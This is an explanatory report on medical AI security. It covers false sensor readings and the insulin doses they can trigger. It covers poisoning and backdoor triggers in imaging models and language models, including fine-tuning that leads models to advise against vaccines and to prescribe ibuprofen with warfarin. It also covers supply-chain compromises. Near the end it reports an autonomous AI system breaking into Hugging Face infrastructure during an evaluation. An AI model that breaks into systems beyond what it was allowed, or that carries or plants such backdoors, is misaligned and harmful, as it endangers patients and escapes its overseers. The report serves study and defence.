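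Some systems measure pulse and breathing with a camera, without touching the patient. Elnawawy and colleagues identified two possible attacks on one of them, Oxehealth Vital Signs. In the first, a nearby attacker uses invisible infrared light to disturb the type of camera the system uses, though the research they cite for this was on self-driving cars. In the second, an attacker uses a software flaw in one compatible camera to alter the video over the internet. Radio interference can also affect image sensors. The size of any disturbance matters because these systems infer a pulse from very slight changes in the picture. Elnawawy and colleagues matched known flaws to the product but did not test whether any of them could produce a false pulse.

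### From a false reading to a dose

A simple rule for correcting high glucose divides the excess over a target by the amount that one unit of insulin lowers it:

dose = (x − T) / S,

where x is the reported glucose, T is the target and S is the fall in glucose per unit. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50. Her true level is 110, so she needs no correction, but her monitor reports 210. The rule gives (210 − 110) / 50 = 2 units.

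If the rule were accurate for her, those two units would lower her glucose by 100 mg/dL, from 110 to 10. Clinicians usually treat a level below 54 as serious hypoglycaemia, which can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. In this example, 1.12 units would be enough to lower her glucose to 54.

The result doesn't depend on how sensitive the patient is to insulin. Since the dose is (x − T) / S and each unit lowers glucose by S, the total fall is x − T. Her glucose therefore ends at g − (x − T), and because x = g + a, this simplifies to

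final glucose = T − a.

Whatever her true level, the rule leaves her below the target by the amount the reading is too high. With a target of 110 mg/dL, a reading that is 56 mg/dL too high takes her to 54. If her true level after lunch is 110, an attacker could cause this by reporting 166, which would look less alarming than 400.

In the glucose experiment, forecasts of 126 mg/dL, just above the fasting threshold, and 499 mg/dL would both count as successes. If an app applied this formula to them, the first would add about a third of a unit, which would probably do little harm, while the second would add nearly eight units.

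The rule only roughly describes how a real body responds to insulin. If the patient's true glucose were 60 and the monitor reported 210, the rule would give a final level of −40, which is impossible. As glucose falls, the liver normally releases more of it, although this response is often impaired in people who have had type 1 diabetes for years. Insulin acts over several hours, so she may feel shaky and eat something before it takes full effect. Her sensitivity to it also changes with exercise, illness and the time of day. Many dosing systems account for insulin that is still active and limit dose size. The figure of 10 mg/dL therefore indicates serious danger but is not a forecast. A single false reading may do less harm than the rule implies, but false readings every five minutes could cause repeated doses and do more harm.

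False low readings are dangerous too, because a patient may go without insulin she needs. The harm usually takes longer to develop, so she has more time to notice it. The risk scores in *Learning from the Good Ones* reflect this, with a weight of 64 for mistaking low glucose for high, 32 for mistaking normal for high, and only 8 for mistaking high for low. The researchers chose these weights themselves because they had no access to specialists, so the order of the weights is more credible than their ratios.

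### An insulin pump compared with a nurse

In fully automatic dosing, a pump can deliver the two unneeded units of insulin before anyone looks at the reading. *GlucOS* (2024) reports that no existing automated insulin delivery system, commercial or open-source, treats security as a primary design constraint. In the design that Elnawawy and colleagues studied in 2025 and 2026, the patient must approve the dose first. This helps if she feels well and wonders why the reading is 210. But she may not have the time or medical knowledge to question a plausible number, and two units is an ordinary dose for many people.

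Suppose the same monitor sends its readings to a clinic, where software alerts a nurse when a value is too high or too low. The nurse can phone the patient, ask how she feels and have her do a finger-prick test. The false 210 then wastes a few minutes but does no physical harm.

A nurse offers much less protection when the attacker hides an emergency. *DSTAN-Med* distinguishes covert attacks, which keep false readings within the normal range so that no alarm sounds, from disruptive attacks, which cause false alarms until staff stop trusting the system.

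| Attack | Automatic pump | Alerts to a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| A true 110 reported as 210 | Delivers insulin the patient doesn't need | The nurse can check before anyone acts |
| A true 45 reported as 110 | Continues background insulin that it should stop | No alert, so the nurse has no reason to check |
| Many false highs | Repeated doses, up to the pump's limits | The nurse may start to ignore real alerts |

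Human review is therefore much better at catching false alarms than false readings that look normal. Nurses would catch some covert attacks if they also contacted patients at random or when readings looked unusually steady, but a clinic monitoring hundreds of people may not have enough staff to do this. The patient's symptoms may be the only warning, and they are least reliable when the patient is asleep or confused by low glucose.

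### A patient who falsifies her own readings

A bus driver with diabetes who may lose her licence if her clinic learns how often her glucose drops at work might move her sensor to her brother's arm before each shift. The clinic's model would then receive accurate readings of her brother's glucose and classify her as low-risk.

If a patient has her brother wear her glucose sensor, this is by definition false data injection, because the readings do not describe her state. It requires no hacking. The sensor is genuine, the phone is hers, and encryption protects her brother's readings on their way to the clinic. She can also falsify the meal records and finger-prick results that Elnawawy and colleagues assume their attacker cannot alter, so in technical terms a patient is one of the most capable attackers the system faces.

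A clinic should not treat every false entry as an attack. A patient whose app consistently gives her too little insulin might enter 20 grams of carbohydrate that she hasn't eaten to get the extra insulin she needs. Her entry is false, but her dose may be closer to correct than the one the app would otherwise have given her. She is working around a badly adjusted product. The danger is that the app or a clinician later relies on the invented meal, for example to recalculate her settings.

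The bus driver's case is different because other people rely on the readings. She hides her low values because her employer and passengers would want to know about them. Calling her an attacker is fair in that sense, but she is also the person most likely to be hurt, since the clinic can't warn her or adjust her treatment without her real readings. If the system also calculated her insulin from her brother's readings, it could give her a dangerous dose.

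A clinic that finds a mismatch can't tell from the data whether a stranger or the patient caused it, and often neither did. Lying on a glucose sensor can make it read too low, and sugar on a finger can make a blood test read too high. In every case, the clinic should first stop automatic dosing from the doubtful readings, take a fresh measurement and ask the patient what happened. Patients are more likely to answer honestly if the clinic hasn't accused them. Clinics can also reduce the incentive to falsify readings by separating those used for treatment from those an employer or insurer uses to judge the patient, so that doctors get accurate readings.

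## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

False device readings can do further harm if a company later uses them to train the next version of its model. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts training data. The attacker may want the model to give wrong answers to everyone who asks about a subject, such as a vaccine. Or the attacker may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in an image or an odd phrase in a message.

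### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a company trains a model to find lung cancer in chest X-rays from many hospitals. A dishonest technician at one hospital takes X-rays that show cancer, adds the same small mark (the trigger) to a corner of each, and labels them healthy. She does this without touching the model or the company's computers.

In a simplified version of such a model,

score = s(x) + w × m,

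where s(x) is the evidence of cancer in the rest of the X-ray, m is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is the weight the model gives the mark. The model reports cancer if the score is above zero.

Training starts with w near zero, and the model learns s(x) mostly from ordinary images, which vastly outnumber the marked ones. Once the model can recognise cancer, a marked X-ray showing cancer might score +4, but its label is "healthy", so the loss is large. Making s(x) less sensitive to cancer would reduce this loss but cause errors on ordinary images, so the training algorithm mostly lowers w instead. When w reaches −8, the marked X-ray scores −4 and the model classifies it as healthy.

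Accuracy on ordinary X-rays stays the same because m is 0 in all of them, so w × m is 0 whatever the value of w. For the same reason, only marked images change w during training, each once per pass through the data. Abtahi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger in three to five passes, regardless of the number of clean samples. A real network, however, spreads the association over many parameters that ordinary images also use, so further training on clean data can weaken it.

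### 250 images among a million

Abtahi and colleagues open with a hypothetical radiology model trained on a million images, and an insider has poisoned 250 of them (0.025%). An X-ray company in this position would almost certainly miss the backdoor with its usual tests.

Suppose a backdoored model classifies 10,000 images from a hospital uninvolved in the attack, and none of the images has the trigger mark. If a clean model would have classified 95% of them correctly, the backdoored model does too.

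The company might instead set aside 10,000 images at random from its own million for testing. On average, two or three of these would be marked, but their labels would also be false, so the model's wrong answers would count as correct. Even if a radiologist first corrected every label, two or three errors would lower the accuracy by no more than about 0.03 percentage points, while chance in selecting the images can easily change it by 0.4 points. Testing the model on marked images would expose the backdoor, but the company would have to know or guess the mark.

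The trigger in Abtahi and colleagues' example is less clear-cut. The model misses early lung cancers mainly in certain demographic groups, and nobody investigates for years because the errors resemble known disparities in care. This attack should be easier to detect than one with an artificial mark, because an ordinary test set includes patients from these groups. The company would see the errors if it reported accuracy for each group separately.

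It should also be harder to carry out, because the training data contain correctly labelled cancers from the same groups. If a group supplied 100,000 of the million images and 1% of them showed cancer, about 1,000 true labels would outnumber the 250 false ones. The model might become less sensitive to cancer in that group, but it would be unlikely to miss every case.

### Medical misinformation in training data

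An attacker can change what a chatbot tells everyone without using a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack in a *Nature Medicine* study, summarised on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, under the title *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Developers of language models collect much of their training text automatically from the web, so an attacker only has to publish false articles where the collecting software will find them. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. The attacker can use the page's code to hide such an article from human visitors.

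The researchers worked with the Pile, a collection of text that developers commonly use for training. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appeared more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered text gave more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

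The team then poisoned a smaller share of the data. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*. This required 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate.

The size of that effect is unclear. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, a model that gave harmful answers 7% of the time would do so 7.3% of the time. If it means percentage points, the rate would rise to nearly 12%. Either way, Tangermann's headline goes too far in declaring the whole model compromised. The passage about LLaMA 2 that TechSpot quotes only projects what an attack on that model would require, although NYU Langone's account describes the team as injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

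More troublingly, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, probably because a modest rise in false answers on some topics has little effect on a score that covers all of medicine. Further training and changes to the prompt did not repair them. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships worked better, catching 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a precision of 81.3% for this check, so nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

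The attack is cheap, but it works only after a developer collects the articles, fails to filter them out and trains a new model on them. A document planted in a chatbot's reference collection can work the same day. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes indirect prompt injection as often more pressing than data poisoning for deployed tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

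### Malicious prompts and poisoned fine-tuning

Poisoning can also happen during fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of poisoning with an attack through the prompt. They used 1,200 hospital discharge notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing, and asked the models to advise on Covid-19 vaccination, prescribe drugs and order diagnostic tests.

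In the prompt attack, the researchers added malicious text to the operator's instructions, which a patient normally can't see. The text made the models argue against the vaccine, prescribe ibuprofen and warfarin together (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or order a list of unnecessary scans. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on these bad answers, and it gave similar advice without the malicious text. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation, in percent.

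| Model and recommendation | No attack | Malicious prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: vaccine | 88.1 | 6.5 | 99.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o: dangerous drug pair | 1.0 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o: MRI scan | 29.9 | 93.5 | 45.5 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B: vaccine | 99.5 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B: dangerous drug pair | 3.0 | 86.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B: MRI scan | 36.0 | 95.5 | 46.8 | 98.0 |

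The two attacks were about equally effective on most of the eight models. The exception was PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model that follows instructions poorly. It prescribed the dangerous pair only 11.4% of the time when given the malicious prompt, but 74.1% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning. Poor instruction-following can therefore protect a model from a malicious prompt without protecting it from poisoned data.

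Yang and colleagues describe backdoors in their introduction, but their experiment did not use a secret trigger. The poisoned models gave bad advice on any patient's notes, so a developer who asked about the vaccine for 20 patients would have noticed the problem at once.

The three medical benchmarks they tried on GPT-4o did not include those questions. The researchers report negligible differences between the clean and poisoned models, which is slightly too strong. On one benchmark, the model poisoned against vaccines scored 69.9% and its clean counterpart scored 73.6%, a gap of more than three standard errors. But 69.9% would not look suspicious to someone who received only the poisoned model.

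Other ways of detecting the poisoning had mixed results. Poisoned versions of Llama-3.3 70B had larger changes to their parameters than clean ones, but this check also requires a clean model for comparison. Rewording the questions reduced the attack's success against fine-tuned GPT-4o by an average of 43 percentage points, but by only about 10 points when the attacker included reworded questions in the poisoned training data. GPT-4 correctly distinguished clean from malicious answers less than 1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the figure probably means GPT-4 accepted nearly all the malicious answers as sound.

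This attacker needs far more control than the technician with her marked X-rays, because the attacker must choose the fine-tuning data and then pass the altered model to others. That second step makes the study relevant to tampered model files as well. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) is also relevant to such files, as it describes implanting false medical facts by editing a finished model.

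### Whether the number or the share matters

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned samples, not on their share of the data. They therefore reject the idea that large datasets offer protection by diluting a few bad samples among millions of good ones.

The claim comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger models. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

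The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. It failed with 100. The poisoned models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

Souly and colleagues then continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters until a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

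All of these were language models, and none of the attacks aimed to cause a wrong diagnosis. A chatbot that suddenly writes gibberish would alarm a patient more than mislead her. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they planted in models trained from scratch survive the safety training that companies normally add, or whether complex behaviour requires more poisoned samples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

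The result fits the simplified X-ray model, because a trigger string that rarely appears in ordinary text has the same advantage as the mark.

Vaccine misinformation has to compete with the large amount of accurate text about vaccines already in the training data. Alber and colleagues assumed that the poisoned share of the data matters, so they projected that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which trained on 20 times as many tokens, would need 20 times as many articles, or 40,000. Their assumption and Souly's finding may both be right, because Souly's finding concerns a trigger that has no such competition.

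Yang and colleagues found that attacks grew stronger as the share of poisoned samples rose. But their training set held 1,000 notes, so a larger share also meant a larger number. The experiment can't separate the two, so it doesn't contradict the idea that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned samples.

### Does the claim hold for medical images?

For imaging, Abtahi and colleagues report that about 200 to 400 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a classifier, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. They cite a 2019 study of image classifiers and describe the evidence as laboratory benchmarks, mostly general image collections with some medical ones. They also cite Souly and colleagues for a range of 100 to 500 samples, but 100 documents were not enough when Souly's team trained models from scratch.

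A similar effect is likely in imaging models. They train in the same basic way as language models and usually make several passes through their data, so each poisoned image has several chances to influence them.

The figure of 250 could be higher or lower for medical images. It came from documents averaging 1,680 tokens each and a change in behaviour that was easy to measure. A medical image gives the model a single label to learn from, and the model may need more examples to learn a faint mark than a bold one. The number could also depend on the scanner, the disease and whether the developer started from an already trained model.

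The claim therefore probably holds when the trigger is an artificial mark, but not when it is a characteristic that thousands of ordinary patients share, because their correct labels counteract the false ones. A researcher could test this by keeping the number of poisoned scans fixed while increasing the clean ones from 10,000 to a million, first with a mark as the trigger and then with a patient's age or sex.

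### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi and colleagues combined findings from 41 security studies with their knowledge of hospital routines to construct eight hypothetical scenarios. They did not attack a working system or document a real case. They rated their confidence in five scenarios as medium, because studies in related fields support them, and in the other three as low.

| Target | How the attacker poisons it | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
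|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Alters images in a hospital's archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Submits biased feedback on its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Submits false feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Shared pathology classifier | Controls one participating hospital | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Models trained on health records | Sends fake patients to appointments | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
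| Organ-transplant allocation | Alters past allocation records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage | Alters records of past crises | Over 1 year | Low |
| Commercial medical foundation model | Poisons the vendor's training data | Over 1 year | Medium |

The detection times are the team's own estimates, based on judgement, and they are inconsistent. The abstract gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, but in the conclusion detection is often expected to take 12 to 24 months or more. The order of the detection times is more believable than the figures, because a transplant programme handles few patients and learns years later whether a transplant succeeded, so a biased model there should take longer to expose than a biased scheduler.

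The scenarios show that some attackers would need little access. A radiology technician, a pathology worker or a data analyst can add or change training samples as part of their ordinary work, without hacking anything. Abtahi and colleagues also list home monitoring devices among the sources of training data.

The fake-patient scenario is closest to telemedicine. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people US$100 to US$400 each to report scripted symptoms at appointments over 12 to 18 months. AI software writes up the visits, and the clinic later trains its models on the notes. Video appointments would presumably make this easier, since the recruits wouldn't have to travel.

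The attack would still be expensive and might fail. In the example, the fake patients describe heart symptoms but add that it is probably just stress, which real patients with heart disease also say. The real patients' diagnoses would compete with the scripted ones in training, so the attacker could not rely much on the claim that a fixed number of poisoned records is enough.

### Training together without pooling records

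Hospitals often can't or won't send patient records to a shared database. In federated learning, they train a model together while each keeps its own data. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each one trains it on local records and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes, updates the model and sends it out again. With 50 hospitals, one round is

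new θ = θ + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀) / 50,

where d₁ is the change from the first hospital, and so on.

A malicious hospital can poison its own records or directly alter the change it returns. Averaging divides its influence by 50, but if the other hospitals' images don't contain the trigger, their changes don't counteract it, and the effect can build up over many rounds. The hospital can also send a larger change. Servers can use averaging rules that discount outliers, but Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers kept their changes within the normal range.

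The arrangement makes the source hard to find because nobody can see all the images. Suppose each of the 50 hospitals has 20,000 images and one of them has added 250 poisoned ones. These make up slightly more than 1% of that hospital's collection, compared with about 0.025% of all the images, so an inspector there might notice the repeated mark. The server never receives the images, and the other hospitals can't inspect them.

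The changes are hard to interpret because honest hospitals also send unusual ones, since they treat different patients and use different scanners. Once the server has averaged the changes, the model contains no record of which hospital contributed what. Storing every change would at least make it possible to look for the round in which the problem began, but some privacy protocols restrict access to individual hospitals' contributions.

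### Does privacy law protect the attacker?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law worsens the problem. To find the fake patients, a health system would have to compare hundreds of people's visits for shared phrases or timing. The US health-privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict this kind of analysis. An institution may need evidence of an attack to justify the search, but only the search could provide it. According to the paper, most institutions avoid large-scale checks of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

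Auditing can be lawful, as Abtahi and colleagues largely concede. They note that HIPAA permits the use of data for health-care operations and that GDPR permits processing for legitimate security interests. Institutions would have to document their reasons, set up formal monitoring and avoid discriminating against patients. The researchers call these operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers, and add that their analysis isn't legal advice.

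Privacy rules are less of an obstacle to checking for poisoned data when a hospital trains a model on its own records. If it has a lawful basis for using them to build a diagnostic product, it can very likely check them for tampering too. Some checks also need no patient identities, such as a search for an identical mark in thousands of X-rays. Privacy rules are a greater obstacle when the evidence is spread across several institutions and none can see enough of it alone. The institutions would need an agreement on who may compare which data, and they are much more likely to reach one before training begins than after patients have been harmed.

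### Biased records that nobody planted

For decades, US doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted the result for race. Abtahi and colleagues report that the formula systematically delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until it was removed in 2022. A model trained on referral decisions from those years could learn to refer Black patients later than other patients with equally damaged kidneys.

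No attacker corrupted these records. The formula was public, and the doctors who used it mostly believed they were following good practice. Calling the records poisoned would wrongly imply an attack and send investigators looking for an intruder. Alber and colleagues use the term "incidental" data poisoning for a related problem, misinformation already widespread online. TechSpot points out that even PubMed, the main database of medical research, contains outdated treatments.

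A patient who waits too long for a transplant because of this bias suffers the same harm as if someone had sabotaged the data. In one respect, the unintended bias is worse than sabotage, because it affects a large part of the data rather than a few hundred samples and needs no trigger. Searching for forged entries won't find it, since every record is authentic. Testing the model on data from the same years won't expose it either, because the model scores well by repeating the old decisions. The developer has to compare the model's recommendations with something the formula did not influence, such as a direct measurement of kidney function.

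Old bias can also hide an attack. In the transplant scenario, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 past records to favour certain centres or groups of patients. If investigators later find that the model disadvantages one group, they may attribute this to the old bias and stop looking. They could check by comparing the training records with older backups, which would reveal the insider's changes but not the effect of the formula.

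A developer who trained a model on those referrals before anyone questioned the formula made an error. One who does so today, knowing why the formula was withdrawn, is responsible for the resulting delays, even though no attacker was involved.

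## Compromised models, software and vendors

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker alters something the victim installs or relies on, such as a model file, a software library or a vendor's cloud service. A hospital that guards its own training data can still install a model that someone tampered with before it arrived.

Suppose a hospital's X-ray model misses cancers. If a technician added marked and mislabelled images to the hospital's own archive, an insider poisoned the data. If an intruder did the same at the company that sold the model, the hospital has suffered a supply-chain compromise. If the company's software has a flaw that an attacker could use, but nobody has altered anything, the hospital has a vulnerability. The hospital should install updates quickly to remove vulnerabilities, but a compromise may arrive in an update.

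### From a public repository to the clinic

A small company that reads chest X-rays for rural clinics may find it too expensive to train a model from scratch. An engineer there might instead download one from a public repository and fine-tune it on a few thousand images. The download contains the weights (the model's parameters) and often a script that loads them. The script uses software libraries, which depend on other libraries that the engineer may never have heard of. The finished model runs in the cloud, receives images from each clinic's image server and gets updates for years.

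| Link | What an attacker could alter | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters, to plant a backdoor or false answers | The developer's checksum, if the change came after publication |
| Loading code | The script, to run commands on the engineer's computer | Reading the script, or running it on an isolated machine and watching what it does |
| Libraries | A release of a package that the script uses | Comparing the package with the project's public source code |
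| Image server | Images on their way to the model | Comparing them with the scanner's own copies |
| Cloud service | The model or its standing instructions, for every customer at once | Resubmitting a fixed set of test images and comparing the results |
| Updates | The new version, before customers install it | Checking the signature, and trying the update on a few machines first |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code almost certainly changes too. But checking the code won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer published the checksum.

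A model's weights are the hardest part of the supply chain to inspect. A programmer can read a script and notice a command that sends files to a stranger, but the weights of a backdoored network and a clean one both look like millions of ordinary numbers. Customers of a cloud service don't have access to the weights. Resubmitting the same test images would expose a crude change, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from those images. The results may also change because the vendor has improved the model.

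Abtahi and colleagues expect hospitals to do little security testing on models they buy. Contracts can prevent a thorough investigation of a vendor's model, and a vendor that discovers a compromise has legal and commercial reasons to hide it.

### Model files that run code when opened

Developers often save models in pickle, a format from the programming language Python that can store almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of these instructions call functions. An ordinary loader follows them without checking whether a function rebuilds a network or deletes a folder. An attacker's command can run as soon as an engineer opens the file, with all the engineer's permissions, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

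A restricted loader accepts only the few instructions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and other simple data. Some newer formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Both approaches stop the file from running code, unless the loader has a flaw. Neither checks how the model behaves, so neither would detect a backdoor in its weights.

MONAI, an open-source toolkit for building medical-imaging models, had two flaws of this kind in versions up to 1.5.0, both listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. In the first, MONAI used restricted loading in one part of its code but not everywhere it loaded checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model (OSV, 2025). Developers often download checkpoints to save training time, and a malicious one could run code on their computers.

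The second flaw was in a MONAI function that automatically unpacked certain pickled entries in the data it processed, without any security check, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-58757 Detail* (2025). A team that built its own models but accepted outside datasets could therefore still be at risk. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) reports that a test exploit ran code.

These advisories show a weakness in MONAI, but none describes an attack on a hospital or harm to a patient. The checkpoint flaw probably endangers developers more than clinics, because a finished product normally loads only its maker's own model. A developer's computer is still a valuable target, since it may hold patients' images and the weights of the next release.

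NIST's entry, last modified on September 19, 2025, lists no fixed version. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) recommends updating to version 1.5.1, so anyone relying on NIST's entry alone might wait for a fix that already exists. OSV's entry for the checkpoint flaw also lists no fix. A product maker should confirm that its version corrects both flaws.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a vendor's software calculates the file's checksum and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. The hospital calculates the checksum of the file it received, then uses the vendor's public key to confirm that the signature matches. If someone changed even a single weight in transit, the check fails.

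A valid signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it. The training data may still be corrupted, the software may be unsafe, and the signer may have stolen the key.

Software from a trusted source can still be malicious, as happened in 2026 with PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library for training neural networks, including medical ones. On April 30, someone published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), describes code that appeared designed to steal credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The maintainers told users to assume their systems were compromised, replace every exposed credential and return to version 2.6.1.

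Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the two malicious releases to a takeover of the publisher's account, but the maintainers were still investigating the cause when they last updated their advisory on May 12. The malicious code could publish infected packages itself, so one victim might spread the attack to others.

Checking only the package's name and publisher would have revealed nothing wrong, but more detailed evidence of its origin exposed the tampering. Costa reports in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that neither version had a matching release on GitHub, where the project keeps its source code, and that the package came from a different machine than the genuine ones. A signature tied to the project's usual build system could have exposed the substitution, but not if the attacker had corrupted the build system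 itself. That happened at the software company SolarWinds, whose customers received malicious code in genuine, signed updates.

This was a real compromise, and it exposed the credentials on any computer that ran the malicious versions. PyPI quarantined those versions within hours, according to Costa, but the advisory doesn't give the number of victims or list any health products among them. For the X-ray company, the greater danger would be an attacker using a stolen key to its cloud storage to copy patients' images or replace the model's weights. The company might remove the bad library without noticing the new weights.

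The repository that hosts the models can also be a target. Hugging Face distributes models from many developers, including MedGemma, the medical model that Buskila tested. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the incident arose during an evaluation of its own models. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company had also verified its published packages as clean.

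The incident exposed internal data and credentials, but there is no evidence that a medical developer downloaded an altered model. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of altered packages does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to alter them. Developers can protect themselves by recording a model's checksum when they first download it. A checksum on the repository's page is less useful after a break-in, because an intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace the checksum.

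### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000, used in hospitals and homes, measures a patient's heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. It can send these readings to a central server. A clinic could also supply them to an AI product, although the device isn't one itself. Hallajiyan and colleagues warn that the maker of the AI software may then be liable for harm from manipulated readings, even if the flaw is in another company's device.

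On January 30, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the Contec CMS8000 monitor had a backdoor, here meaning a hidden way into a device rather than behaviour that a model has learned. CISA had investigated unusual network traffic while testing Contec's fix for another flaw. According to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), all three firmware versions it tested could contact a fixed internet address, copy files from it and overwrite the monitor's own software. The monitor did not check the files or record which ones it had replaced. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital, and CISA considered it very unlikely that this was a normal update mechanism.

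The monitor also sent patient data to the same address after starting up. CISA demonstrated this on a simulated network with an invented patient. It saw the monitor try to reach the university's address, but saw no communication with it.

After taking a monitor apart, the security company Claroty instead concluded in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that the function is most likely an insecure design with no malicious intent. Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central server. If a hospital does this, the readings should stay on its local network. But Contec chose a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks, so a monitor in a hospital with a different setup may try to connect to a server at the university. Claroty found no server there offering the files.

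Claroty could trigger the update only by pressing a button while the monitor was starting. In February 2025, CISA added this as a separate vulnerability and credited Claroty with finding it. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* describes another trigger, an attempt to update the device from its menu. Both triggers require someone to operate the monitor, but the data transfer does not. CISA kept the label "hidden functionality".

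The address printed in the manual is good evidence against a secret spying operation, since a spy would have little reason to publish it. It is weaker evidence that users knew what the monitor did. The FDA defines a backdoor as hidden functionality that users aren't told about, and an instruction to give a server a certain address doesn't reveal that the monitor will install unchecked files from that server. Careless design seems the more likely explanation, but the firmware alone can't show what its programmers intended.

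A careless design can be just as dangerous. In a demonstration presented in 2022, Claroty impersonated the address, installed its own software on a monitor, displayed false vital signs and made the device unusable, as ransomware would. If a clinic's AI relied on those readings, this would be false data injection.

The argument about intent has also drawn attention away from a more severe flaw in the same monitor. An attacker could run code on it by sending specially formed network messages, without anyone touching the device. In its advisory, CISA rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, compared with 7.7 for each of the two update functions, and warns that an attacker could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a shared network at once.

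Contec eventually released a patch that removes all of the monitor's networking, as FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) announced in July. A patched monitor shows readings only to someone near the patient, so it is useless for remote care. Some owners may not know they have a Contec monitor, because Epsimed sells the same device as the MN-120. The FDA still calls the function a backdoor but knows of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the vulnerabilities.

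The CMS8000 is known to have serious weaknesses and may have exposed patients' data. Unless Contec built the function for misuse, this was a vulnerability rather than a supply-chain compromise, though anyone who gained control of the address could turn it into one.

Politicians have treated the matter as more settled. In March 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott cited the federal warnings when he ordered a security review of state-owned medical facilities. He promised not to let China "spy on Texans", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas Governor orders cybersecurity audit of Chinese medical devices* (2026). Two months later, US senator Cotton (2026) cited the same warnings in a letter to the FDA requesting a review of Chinese-made devices cleared before March 29, 2023. There may be good reasons to check these devices, but neither CISA nor Claroty reported seeing a real patient's data reach the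 university.

### How far one compromised vendor could reach

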